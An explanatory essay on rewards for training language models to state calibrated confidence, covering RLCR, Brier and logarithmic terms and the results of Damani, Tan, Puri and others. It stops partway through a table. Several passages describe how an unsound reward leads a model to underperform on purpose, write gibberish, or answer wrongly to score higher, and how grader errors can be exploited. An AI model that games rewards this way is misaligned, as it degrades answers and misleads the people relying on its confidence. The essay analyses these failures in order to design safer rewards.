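In the examples so far, the model can choose between answers with different success probabilities. On a hard question, it might have only one plausible answer. Tan and colleagues show that an unsound reward is still unsafe in that case, because a model can always lower its own chance of success.

Suppose the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, but W is higher at some smaller value p′. The model can give its best answer with probability p′/p and gibberish the rest of the time, always stating a confidence of p′. Its overall chance of being right is (p′/p) · p = p′, so its stated confidence is calibrated and it earns W(p′), which is more than W(p).

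With λ = 1 and k = 2, a model with a 20% chance of being right earns −0.12 by answering honestly. If it answers seriously half the time and states 10% throughout, it earns −0.08. If it instead states 0 when it writes gibberish and 20% when it doesn't, it averages −0.06. Writing gibberish every time earns 0. Under a proper rule W bends upward, so its highest value between 0 and p is always at one of the two ends, and the best strategy is either to make a full attempt every time or to write gibberish every time.

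When a reward makes giving up worthwhile on some questions but not others, the usual measures of calibration can hide the damage. Imagine twenty questions, ten on which the model has an 80% chance of being right and ten on which it has a 30% chance. One model tries them all and the other gives empty answers with zero confidence on the hard ones. Both state honest confidence, and each is right as often as expected:

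| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average squared error | Average reward, k = 1 | Average reward, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every question | 55% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.185 | 0.365 | 0.18 |
| Gives up on the hard ones | 40% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The second model scores better on AUROC and squared error, and no worse on ECE, because its wrong answers have become easy to recognize. Only accuracy gets worse. But accuracy isn't a reliable warning during training, because it may rise overall while the model is giving up on some questions, as Tan and colleagues point out. A falling success rate measured only on hard questions would be a clearer sign.

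### Earlier versions of the result

The same problem arises whenever someone both forecasts an outcome and influences it. Economists and computer scientists had worked out much of the solution before anyone applied it to language models. The constant bonus that Shuford and colleagues added in 1966 for students who supply their own answers plays the role of λ. According to Tan and colleagues, their general formula for payoffs guarantees honest probabilities but not necessarily the best answer.

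Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied the problem in prediction markets, where people profit from accurate forecasts. They warned that a company's internal market on whether a product will be released successfully may encourage sabotage, and they characterized all the proper scoring rules that don't reward such undesirable actions. An employee who can make the release fail and profit from predicting it is in much the same position as a model that can write gibberish and be rewarded for predicting that its answer is wrong.

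The closest match is a problem about expert advice in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, where a firm asks an expert to recommend an action and predict its outcome. The firm follows the recommendation and pays the expert based on the prediction and the actual outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that scoring the prediction alone would lead the expert to recommend a bad action with a certain outcome over a good action with an uncertain one. They credit Othman and Sandholm with first studying this problem, in 2010, with two possible outcomes. The language-model case also has two outcomes, "correct" and "wrong", and the model's answer is the recommendation.

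Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to pay the expert in shares of the project, at a price that rises as the expert buys more. RLCR's reward, 2qx − q², has exactly this form. Suppose a share pays 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. By stating confidence q, the model buys 2q shares for a total price of q², and the last share costs q. The model maximises its expected reward by buying until the price reaches its true confidence p, so the number of shares it buys reveals p. Because the model owns shares in its answer, it also earns more when the answer is correct.

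With k = 2, the reward is (4q − 1)x − 2q². The number of shares is 4q − 1, which is negative when q is below 0.25. At zero confidence, the model has in effect sold one share short and loses 1 if its answer is correct. Oesterheld and Conitzer rule out this arrangement in general, requiring that an expert never be able to profit from the project's failure.

They also prove that a reward favouring the best recommendation can strictly encourage honesty about the recommendation's expected value, but not about any other feature of its outcome. This limit does not matter for right-or-wrong answers, because the expected value is the probability of success. But if a grader awards 0, ½ or 1, a model can learn to state its expected mark honestly, while a strict incentive to state its chance of full marks honestly would distort its choice of answer.

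One confidence number is enough even when the model has hundreds of possible answers to choose from. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, study how many quantities a forecaster has to report for someone to recover a given fact about the forecaster's beliefs. They construct a loss that is lowest when the forecaster reports both the choice with the smallest expected loss and the value of that expected loss. One of their examples is the probability of the most likely outcome, which takes two reports to recover, however many outcomes there are. An earlier, more restrictive approach needed almost the full list of probabilities. For a language model, the two reports are the answer and the stated confidence.

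### Optimal responses and noisy graders

These results identify the responses with the highest expected reward, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. A model that starts out overconfident can earn less by answering than by giving an empty answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Suppose it states 90% confidence on questions where it has a 40% chance of being right. Under RLCR it earns 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.81 = −0.09 on average. Lowering its confidence to 40% would raise that to 0.16. The theorem only compares answers whose stated confidence matches their chance of being right, so it doesn't apply until the model has learned to state its confidence accurately. Before then, any answer whose chance of being right is less than half its stated confidence earns less on average than an empty one.

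This was the situation at the start of Damani and colleagues' experiments. The average RLCR reward is accuracy minus average squared error. Their untrained model had 39.7% accuracy and an average squared error of 0.53 on HotpotQA, so its average reward was about −0.13 per question. Training still raised accuracy instead of producing empty answers, but the reward's theoretical properties alone don't explain why.

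The best-answer condition also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Under RLCR, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.0001 on average and a refusal earns 0, so a model that doesn't know the answer does best by guessing with very low confidence. Tan and colleagues leave open whether users want this. When a question lacks the information needed to answer it, a designer might prefer the model to say "not enough information" with full confidence, which would require the grader to accept that answer as correct.

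Finally, p is the chance that the grader marks the answer correct, which may differ from the chance that it is correct. Suppose a grader compares strings and rejects 20% of correct answers because of their wording, such as "in the year 1869" when the reference is "1869". Suppose it also accepts 5% of wrong answers. If an answer has a chance r of really being correct, the grader accepts it with probability

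p = 0.80r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.05 + 0.75r.

When an answer has a 90% chance of being correct (r = 0.9), it has a 72.5% chance of being accepted (p = 0.725). Under RLCR, a model that states 72.5% gets an average reward of 0.526, and one that truthfully states 90% gets 0.495. Training therefore pushes the model to understate its confidence in good answers. It also pushes the model to overstate its confidence in very poor ones, because an answer that is certainly wrong still has a 5% chance of acceptance, and stating 5% maximizes the average reward.

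If the grader makes these errors equally often for every answer, p still rises with r, and the best answer remains the one most likely to be true. If the error rates differ between answers, the reward can also favour a different answer. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being true, but the grader recognizes its wording only 70% of the time. Another has a 50% chance of being true and a standard wording that the grader always recognizes. If the grader never accepts wrong answers, it accepts the first with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.50, so the answer less likely to be true has the higher expected reward. A plain correctness reward has the same bias, but adding a proper score also trains the model to state the probability that the grader will accept its answer as its confidence that the answer is true.

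No choice of λ or scoring rule can fix this, because the reward depends on the truth only through the grader's verdict. The remedy is a better grader or questions that are easier to grade. Damani and colleagues found that grading errors in mathematics datasets could be significant and make training unstable. For their mathematics runs, they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

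## How RLCR trains a model with a Brier term

Under RLCR, a response scores 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not, minus the squared difference between that score and its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, once on factual questions and once on mathematics. On the factual questions, calibration error fell almost to zero with no measurable loss of accuracy. The gains were smaller on mathematics and on other models, where training often brought stated confidence roughly in line with overall accuracy but didn't lower it for the answers more likely to be wrong.

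### One response, from prompt to update

The prompt tells the model to write its reasoning (tagged "think"), its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1, in that order and each in its own tags. For HotpotQA, the prompt also tells the model to name specific uncertainties in the analysis, mention other approaches that might lead to a different answer, and not try to fix anything. Damani and colleagues used a shorter prompt for mathematics, because these guidelines brought no further benefit there.

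One of the paper's sample questions asks for the nationality of Jacques Sernas, an actor in *Fugitive in Trieste*. The supplied paragraphs mention several of his French and Italian films but never his nationality. The trained model reasons that he is probably French or Italian and answers "French". In its analysis, it notes that the text has no direct information on this and that he might have ties to both countries, then states a confidence of 0.4.

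In training, a program would score this response as follows:

1. It extracts the answer and compares it with the reference, which is "Lithuanian-born French". HotpotQA training requires an exact match, so x = 0.
2. It extracts the confidence, q = 0.4.
3. It computes x − (q − x)² = 0 − 0.16 = −0.16.
4. It adds a format reward if all the tags are present and in the right order.

The format reward has the same weight as the calibration reward. Every properly formatted response receives it, so it doesn't affect comparisons between those responses. Exact match gives no credit for a partly correct answer. The untrained model's answer "Italian", given with a confidence of 0.8, is arguably half right but would earn −0.64.

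GRPO then compares the response with others to the same prompt. Here are four possible responses, with the advantages they would have if they made up a whole group:

| Response | Correctness reward | Brier term | Total | Advantage, RLCR | Advantage, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, q = 0.9 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.865 | 0.5 |
| Right, q = 0.2 | 1 | −0.64 | 0.36 | 0.235 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, q = 0.2 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.165 | −0.5 |
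| Wrong, q = 0.9 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.935 | −0.5 |

RLVR reinforces the two right answers equally and discourages the two wrong ones equally. RLCR reinforces the confident right answer almost four times as strongly as the doubtful one, and it discourages the confident mistake more than five times as strongly as the doubtful one. Under RLCR, correct answers earn between 0 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and 0, so a wrong answer can't earn more than a right one, whatever confidence the model states.

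The same advantage applies to every token of the response, including the reasoning and the analysis, so the training signal for confidence is rather indirect. A confidence of 0.2 is sensible for a wrong answer, but the response still gets a negative advantage in this group because the right answers scored higher. The model learns to state low confidence in such answers only because training lowers the probability of stating 0.9 more strongly than that of stating 0.2.

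### The training set-up

Damani and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. They sampled 32 responses per prompt and went through the data once. They left out the KL penalty, which is usually used to keep the model close to its starting point, and GRPO's division by the spread of rewards.

The factual training set has 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions come with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with only one, and a third with neither. The model's chance of answering correctly therefore varies widely between questions, and it can often judge that chance by checking whether the evidence is there. The mathematics set has 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solves at most 70% of the time.

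The main comparison is with RLVR on the same starting model. RLVR does not train the model to state its confidence, so the researchers appended a sentence after its answer asking for its confidence as a number. They also trained separate classifiers, each a 7-billion-parameter model that reads the question and the RLVR model's solution and predicts whether the answer is right. Each classifier baseline requires training and running two large models.

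### Results on HotpotQA and mathematics

The HotpotQA test used 1,000 questions with both needed paragraphs present:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Average squared error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLVR + classifier (log loss) | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLVR + probability of answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
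| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The accuracy estimates have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the gap between RLCR and RLVR could easily be noise. These margins come from resampling the test questions and don't include variation between training runs. RLCR does slightly better than the classifier on every calibration measure, without needing a second model.

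The improvement in AUROC is less remarkable than the one in ECE, because the average probability that the RLVR model assigned to its own answer tokens separated right from wrong answers about as well as RLCR's stated confidence did. But those probabilities were far too high, because the model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning. RLCR's squared error of 0.21 is also only slightly lower than the 0.235 that a model with the same accuracy would get by stating 62% every time.

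RLCR did better on 500 held-out questions with the same mix of missing paragraphs as in training. Its accuracy was 44.4%, its AUROC 0.80 and its squared error 0.19, compared with 0.247 for always stating the average accuracy as the confidence. Telling a question with no evidence from one with full evidence is presumably easier than ranking questions that all have full evidence. The classifiers' AUROCs were again slightly lower, at 0.77 and 0.79.

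On mathematics, averaged over the test sets GSM8K, MATH-500 and Big-Math, the results were more mixed:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Average squared error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| RLVR + classifier (log loss) | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| RLCR after supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

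RLCR matched the classifier's ECE but was clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K its squared error was 0.10, slightly worse than the 0.093 from always stating its accuracy on that test. On MATH-500 it was 0.23, against 0.24 for the same constant strategy. (The constant strategy does have an advantage, since it uses the accuracy on each test set, which the model can't know beforehand.)

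Damani and colleagues noticed that the model's analyses of its mathematical solutions were generic and rarely referred to particular steps. For the warm-up version, they had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, analyze 500 solutions without giving confidence numbers, then trained the model to imitate those analyses before starting RLCR. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78, which suggests that poor analyses had limited it. But accuracy on non-mathematical datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put a seemingly random number between the answer tags. A one-line warning against this in the prompt brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

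Outside the training subject, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an average ECE of 0.21 on six datasets, against 0.46 for RLVR. The RLCR model trained on mathematics averaged 0.25 on five datasets, against 0.49. RLVR was better calibrated on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.09 against 0.30 for RLCR. Both models were right about 90% of the time on that dataset, so RLVR's usual near-certainty happened to be close to its accuracy.

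MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a news article about the work, reports that RLCR reduced calibration error "by up to 90 percent". That describes the best case, HotpotQA, where the error fell from 0.37 to 0.03, or about 92%. On mathematics, it fell by about 62%.

### The written analysis and the range of confidence

RLCR differs from RLVR in both its reward and its prompt, since only RLCR asks for an analysis of uncertainty. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues told the trained RLCR model to skip the analysis and gave the RLVR model the prompt that asks for one. On HotpotQA:

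| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Average squared error | ECE | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 249 |
| RLCR without analysis | 61.7% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 113 |
| RLVR with analysis | 62.3% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 224 |
| RLVR without analysis | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 92 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Asking for an analysis lowers RLVR's ECE by only 0.03, while RLCR without the analysis is still far better calibrated than either RLVR version. The analysis more than doubles the length of an RLCR response, so it might be worth leaving out when speed matters. However, this model wrote analyses throughout its training, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn without writing them.

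The researchers also trained classifiers to predict from a response's text whether it was correct. They gave some classifiers RLCR responses, keeping the analysis but removing the stated confidence, and gave others RLVR responses. Small classifiers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, made better predictions from the RLCR text. At 7 billion parameters the results were similar, perhaps because a larger classifier can find the weak points in a solution without the analysis. The RLCR text therefore seems to make useful information easier for small classifiers to use, though the two sets of responses also came from different models.

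The histograms of stated confidence show that the main HotpotQA model used the whole range rather than stating its average accuracy every time. Many answers had confidence between 0.4 and 0.8, with a fair number above and below, and accuracy rose roughly in line with confidence. The RLVR model's confidence was almost always between 0.9 and 1.

The model's confidence also varied within a single question. The researchers had the model answer each question 16 times from scratch and, separately, write 16 analyses of the same finished solution. Confidence varied considerably more across the attempts than across the analyses, as it should, because different attempts can lead to different answers. When the model gave several different answers to the same HotpotQA question, its average confidences in them added up to about 1, as the probabilities of competing answers should if one of them is correct.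 On other datasets, the totals were often above 1.

### Repeats on other models

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Accuracy again held up, but confidence was much less informative:

| Starting model | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Average squared error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | RLVR | 61.7% | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | RLCR | 61.3% | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
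| Qwen3-8B | RLVR | 62.7% | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 61.8% | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

OLMo's squared error is what it would have got by stating 61% confidence on every question. Qwen3's is worse, and its ECE of 0.23 means it was still very overconfident on the kind of question it had trained on. All three models were trained with the same reward, so the excellent result on Qwen2.5-7B must depend partly on that model or on how well the training settings suited it.

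*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) suggests an explanation. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Training can only reinforce numbers that the model samples, so the model has little chance to learn that 0.2 would sometimes score better. When Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. The model moved between a few numbers it stated often instead of learning to separate right from wrong answers. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

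To fix this, they fine-tune the model on a balanced range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. This improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for RLCR and four other methods. The improvement supports their explanation, although the fine-tuning also teaches the model something about which answers should get low confidence.

Other groups have used RLCR as a baseline for their own methods, with mixed results. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics and found that the calibration carried over well to AMC competition problems but only to a limited extent to factual questions from Natural Questions. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), RLCR had lower accuracy and higher calibration error than plain GRPO. The calibration comparison is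 uneven, because the GRPO model's confidence came from a probe, while the RLCR model stated its own. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, so these results are weaker evidence against RLCR than a dedicated replication would be.

A model's internal state can also contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which did not use RLCR, found that a linear probe of Qwen3-14B's internal state had a much lower calibration error on factual questions than the model's stated confidence. Fine-tuning a model to state the probe's estimates reduced ECE on datasets outside the training data from 0.542 to 0.113.

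The RLCR runs by Damani and colleagues, and the later ones on Qwen3-8B, used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A larger model might have more self-knowledge that the reward could train it to express, or it might be better at exploiting mistakes in the grader. The tasks were also limited to questions with short answers that a program or another model could check. A long report can be partly right, so a single verdict x and a single confidence q would give little information about it.

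### Several answers in one response

In March 2026, several of the same researchers extended RLCR to responses that list several possible answers, each with its own confidence. A doctor who sees a patient with abdominal pain and fever, for instance, needs a list of plausible causes more than a single best guess. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, reward a response with K answers by

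R = (x₁ + … + x_K) − (1/K) × [(q₁ − x₁)² + … + (q_K − x_K)²].

One sample response in the paper assigns confidences of 0.45 to pulmonary embolism, 0.35 to pneumonia and 0.20 to tuberculosis. The reference list for that patient includes pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The two correct answers earn 2, and the average squared error is (0.2025 + 0.4225 + 0.64)/3 ≈ 0.42. Subtracting the error gives a total reward of about 1.58.

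Puri and colleagues don't state a theorem for this reward, but the best-answer argument carries over. The correctness rewards add up while the Brier terms are averaged, so each answer separately contributes x − (q − x)²/K. This is the earlier reward with λ = 1 and k = 1/K. The best report for each answer is still its own success probability, and with honest confidence the answer contributes

W(p) = p − p(1 − p)/K

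on average. For K above 1, the slope of W is positive everywhere, so replacing any answer with a likelier one always raises the expected total. The best response is therefore the K distinct answers with the highest individual chances of being correct. This holds even when the answers compete with each other, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent.

The averaging also strengthens the reward for finding correct answers relative to the penalty for misstated confidence. With K = 3, raising an answer's chance of being correct from 0 to 10% adds 0.07 to the expected reward, compared with 0.01 under RLCR. Misstating one confidence by 0.3 lowers the expected reward by 0.03, compared with 0.09 under RLCR.

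The reward also has two format rules. A response that repeats an answer earns no reward. When only one answer can be correct, a response whose confidences add up to more than 1 loses its format reward. The second rule doesn't penalize honesty, because honest probabilities for competing answers never add up to more than 1.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time. They compared it with a single-answer RLCR model, sampled three times, on medical diagnosis (DDXPlus), HotpotQA questions with one or both needed paragraphs missing, and short programming tasks (MBPP):

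| Dataset | Model | Average number correct | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Single-answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | Multi-answer | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA | Single-answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-answer | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| MBPP | Single-answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
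| MBPP | Multi-answer | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

The multi-answer model found more correct answers on all three datasets and used less than half as many tokens, but on DDXPlus its first answer was right much less often. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so the model isn't rewarded for putting the best one first, although the researchers found that it generally did.

The programming result should be read with care because two programs count as different if their code has a different structure, even if they use the same method. In one example from the version trained without confidence, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, but one stores the text in a variable first. A correct program earns the same reward whether it uses a new method or slightly rewrites another program.

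Calibration worsened on HotpotQA, where the ECE of the top answer rose from 0.13 to 0.31. Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if one of its answers had to be correct, though fewer than 30% of its responses contained the correct answer. The reward favours lower numbers only slightly. If the true chances were 0.19, 0.05 and 0.03, stating 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 instead would reduce the reward by only about 0.06 on average. The researchers had expected that the model might try lower totals and learn from the higher rewards, but this didn't happen.

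## Bounded, unbounded and skewed penalties

A Brier term is safe once a correct answer is worth at least as much as the term's weight, but no finite correctness reward makes a logarithmic term safe. The Brier score is bounded, and a bounded proper score can favour a wrong answer over a right one only by a limited amount, so a large enough correctness reward always outweighs it. A reward doesn't have to be bounded to be safe, however, because it can have an unlimited penalty for wrong answers and still be safe. The logarithmic term is unsafe because its penalty for correct answers also grows without limit as the model's stated confidence approaches zero.

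### A safe reward with an unlimited penalty

Tan and colleagues tested a reward that they call the Brier-log hybrid. A correct answer earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q), which falls without limit as q approaches 1. The expected reward is

pq + (1 − p)(q + ln(1 − q)) = q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its slope in q is

1 − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q)/(1 − q).

The slope is positive below p and negative above it, so the reward is strictly proper. The honest expected reward is

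W(p) = p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

with slope −ln(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 and positive everywhere else. A likelier answer therefore always earns more. An honest answer earns 0.005 on average at p = 0.1, 0.153 at p = 0.5 and 0.670 at p = 0.9.

The payoffs show where the hybrid differs from a logarithmic term with a correctness reward of 1:

| Stated confidence q | Hybrid, correct | Hybrid, wrong | 1 + ln q, correct | ln(1 − q), wrong |
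|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.00005 | −3.61 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.005 | −1.30 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.31 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.89 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 | 0.99 | −4.61 |

Both rewards punish confident mistakes severely. At 10% confidence, though, the logarithmic reward gives −1.30 for a correct answer and −0.11 for a wrong one, so a model that expects to state 10% gets a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly. The hybrid doesn't create this incentive, because it rewards a correct answer more than a wrong one at every confidence above zero.

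Reversing the hybrid confirms that it matters whether correct or wrong answers carry the unlimited penalty. In the reversed version, a correct answer earns 1 − q + ln q and a wrong one earns 1 − q. This reward is also strictly proper, but its only unlimited penalty falls on correct answers given with low confidence. No finite reward for correctness can offset that penalty at every confidence level.

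The unbounded penalty reduces a calibrated model's average reward very little. If the model states 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time, it loses about 3.6 on the one question in a hundred that it gets wrong, an average of 0.036 per question.

### Averaging over abstention thresholds

Tan and colleagues credit the hybrid to Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), who proposed it in *BAS* as a measure for evaluating models and derived it from Kalai and colleagues' quiz. In that quiz, a correct answer scores 1, a blank scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t) at threshold t.

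A reward with a fixed penalty for wrong answers sets a single confidence threshold for answering, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains. A model trained this way suits users with one particular tolerance for error.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted one model that would work for every threshold t. They first drew t at random for each training question and stated it in the prompt. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. They then had the model state its confidence q instead, counted the model as answering whenever q was at least t, and averaged the score over all thresholds.

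What this average looks like depends on the scale of the quiz. With the original scores and every threshold weighted equally, a correct answer earns 1 in each quiz with a threshold up to q:

∫₀^q 1 dt = q.

A wrong answer earns

−∫₀^q t/(1 − t) dt = q + ln(1 − q).

This is the hybrid, as Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues derived it.

Wu, Liu and colleagues instead rescaled each quiz so that a correct answer always earns 1 and a wrong one −1. To do this, multiply the original scores by 2(1 − t) and add 2t − 1, which leaves a blank worth 2t − 1. Answering still pays exactly when p is above t. Averaging over equally weighted thresholds, a correct answer now earns

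∫₀^q 1 dt + ∫_q^1 (2t − 1) dt = q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²,

and a wrong one earns −q + (q − q²) = −q². This is the RLCR reward.

With equal weights, the reward is therefore unbounded for the original quizzes and bounded for the rescaled ones. In the original quizzes, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5 and 99 at t = 0.99, so the strictest quizzes contribute heavily to the average. After rescaling, the gap between right and wrong is 2 in every quiz. Wu, Liu and colleagues say their method removes the need to tune the balance between accuracy and calibration rewards. It does avoid weights that would reward wrong answers, but the designer still has to decide how much each threshold should count.

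Changing the weights changes the reward, but Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues prove that the average is strictly proper for any positive weighting w(t) of the original scores. No such average can produce the logarithmic score, because it would need a weight of 1/t, which adds up to infinity near t = 0. Wu, Liu and colleagues approximate it by leaving out thresholds below ε and above 1 − ε. They use the rescaled quiz with weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)). Apart from a small constant, this gives a correctness reward of 1 plus a clipped logarithmic term with weight 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.001, that weight is about 0.14, and the whole reward stays between −1 and 1.

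In one study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on mathematics and evaluated on how much abstaining improved its ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over thresholds and on a log scale. The improvement on the BeyondAIME competition problems was 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. Each figure is relative to the same model answering every question, so the higher one doesn't mean that the small model solved more problems.

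### Arguments for a bounded penalty

The simplest argument for a Brier term is that it needs no special treatment at 0 or 1. The hybrid needs a cap near 1, and a logarithmic term needs caps near both 0 and 1. The cap determines the largest penalty for a mistake. Tan and colleagues had models state a whole number from 0 to 100, added 0.5 and divided by 101, so "100" meant 0.995 and the hybrid's worst reward was −4.3. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues capped confidence at 0.9999 in their evaluations, which makes the worst score −8.2. RLCR's worst reward is −1 without any cap.

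A large penalty can also distort the comparison between responses in a group. Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Four answers are right and three are wrong, all at 60% confidence, and the eighth is wrong at "100" on Tan and colleagues' scale:

| Response | RLCR reward | RLCR advantage | Hybrid reward | Hybrid advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 60% (four) | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
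| Wrong at 60% (three) | −0.36 | −0.52 | −0.32 | 0.04 |
| Wrong at "100" (one) | −0.99 | −1.15 | −4.31 | −3.96 |

Under the hybrid, one very low-scoring response lowers the group average so much that the three ordinary wrong answers score slightly above it, and the update makes them more likely. This effect averages out over many groups, so it adds noise to the updates without changing their average direction.

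The noise in the reward depends on how well calibrated the model already is. For a given answer and stated confidence, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two payoffs, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. For a calibrated model, the hybrid is less noisy than RLCR at p = 0.5, with a variance of 0.12 against 0.25, but noisier at p = 0.99, with 0.21 against 0.04. If a model states 99% confidence but is right only half the time, the variance is 5.3 under the hybrid and 0.98 under RLCR. Models often start out overconfident, so the hybrid is likely to be noisiest early in training.

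The same problem affects evaluation. Greenberg notes that measuring a forecaster's skill accurately may take many more predictions when large outliers are possible. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses the hybrid to score the confidence of AI agents, warns that one failed attempt with near-certain confidence can dominate the result.

### Arguments for a steeper penalty

A Brier term barely distinguishes 99% confidence from 99.9%, although 99% means one mistake in every hundred answers and 99.9% means one in every thousand. That difference would matter to someone who relies on thousands of answers without checking them. Compared with stating 99%, a model that is right 99% of the time but states 99.9% loses an average of 0.00008 per question under RLCR and 0.014 under the hybrid, about 170 times as much.

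The hybrid reward distinguishes between small probabilities no better than RLCR does. Stating 0.1% when the chance is 1% barely lowers the expected reward under either. The logarithmic score penalizes that error noticeably, but its steepness near zero also makes it unsafe.

Training may benefit little from the extra precision near 1. A mistake that happens once in a thousand answers rarely appears in a batch, and a scale of whole percentages can't express 99.9%. Grading errors are a bigger obstacle. If the grader rejects 1% of correct answers, even a perfect model is marked correct only 99% of the time. Stating 99.9% would then bring a penalty of 5.9 for each correct answer rejected.

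No published work seems to have measured reward variance under bounded and unbounded penalties, or how well models trained with each are calibrated at confidence levels above 99%. The nearest evidence is from Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, who used the hybrid to score twelve existing models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%), but their hybrid scores were −2.97 and −1.26 because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100%. Models with similar calibration error can therefore differ greatly in their most confident mistakes, though this doesn't show that training with a steeper penalty would fix those mistakes.

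Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues also adjusted the models' confidence after the fact, using a curve fitted to other questions. This raised Llama's score from −2.97 to 0.02. Llama answered only 19.4% of these questions correctly, and stating 19.4% confidence every time would also have scored 0.02. Most of the gain came from removing extreme confidence, and the adjustment did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

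### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

The hybrid penalizes overstatement more than understatement. Tan and colleagues use this kind of asymmetry to arrange safe rewards along a spectrum. They start from the miscalibration penalty, which is W(p) minus the expected reward for stating q instead of p. A reward has an overconfidence bias if it always penalizes overstating p less than understating it by the same amount, and an underconfidence bias if it always penalizes overstating p more.

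The spectrum runs from the plain correctness reward at the overconfident end to the hybrid at the underconfident end, with RLCR in the middle. Two families of rewards fill the gaps, named Overconfidence and Underconfidence, each followed by a number that sets how far it lies from RLCR. Here is what six of the rewards charge for an error of 0.2 in either direction when p = 0.7:

| Reward | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 |
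|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
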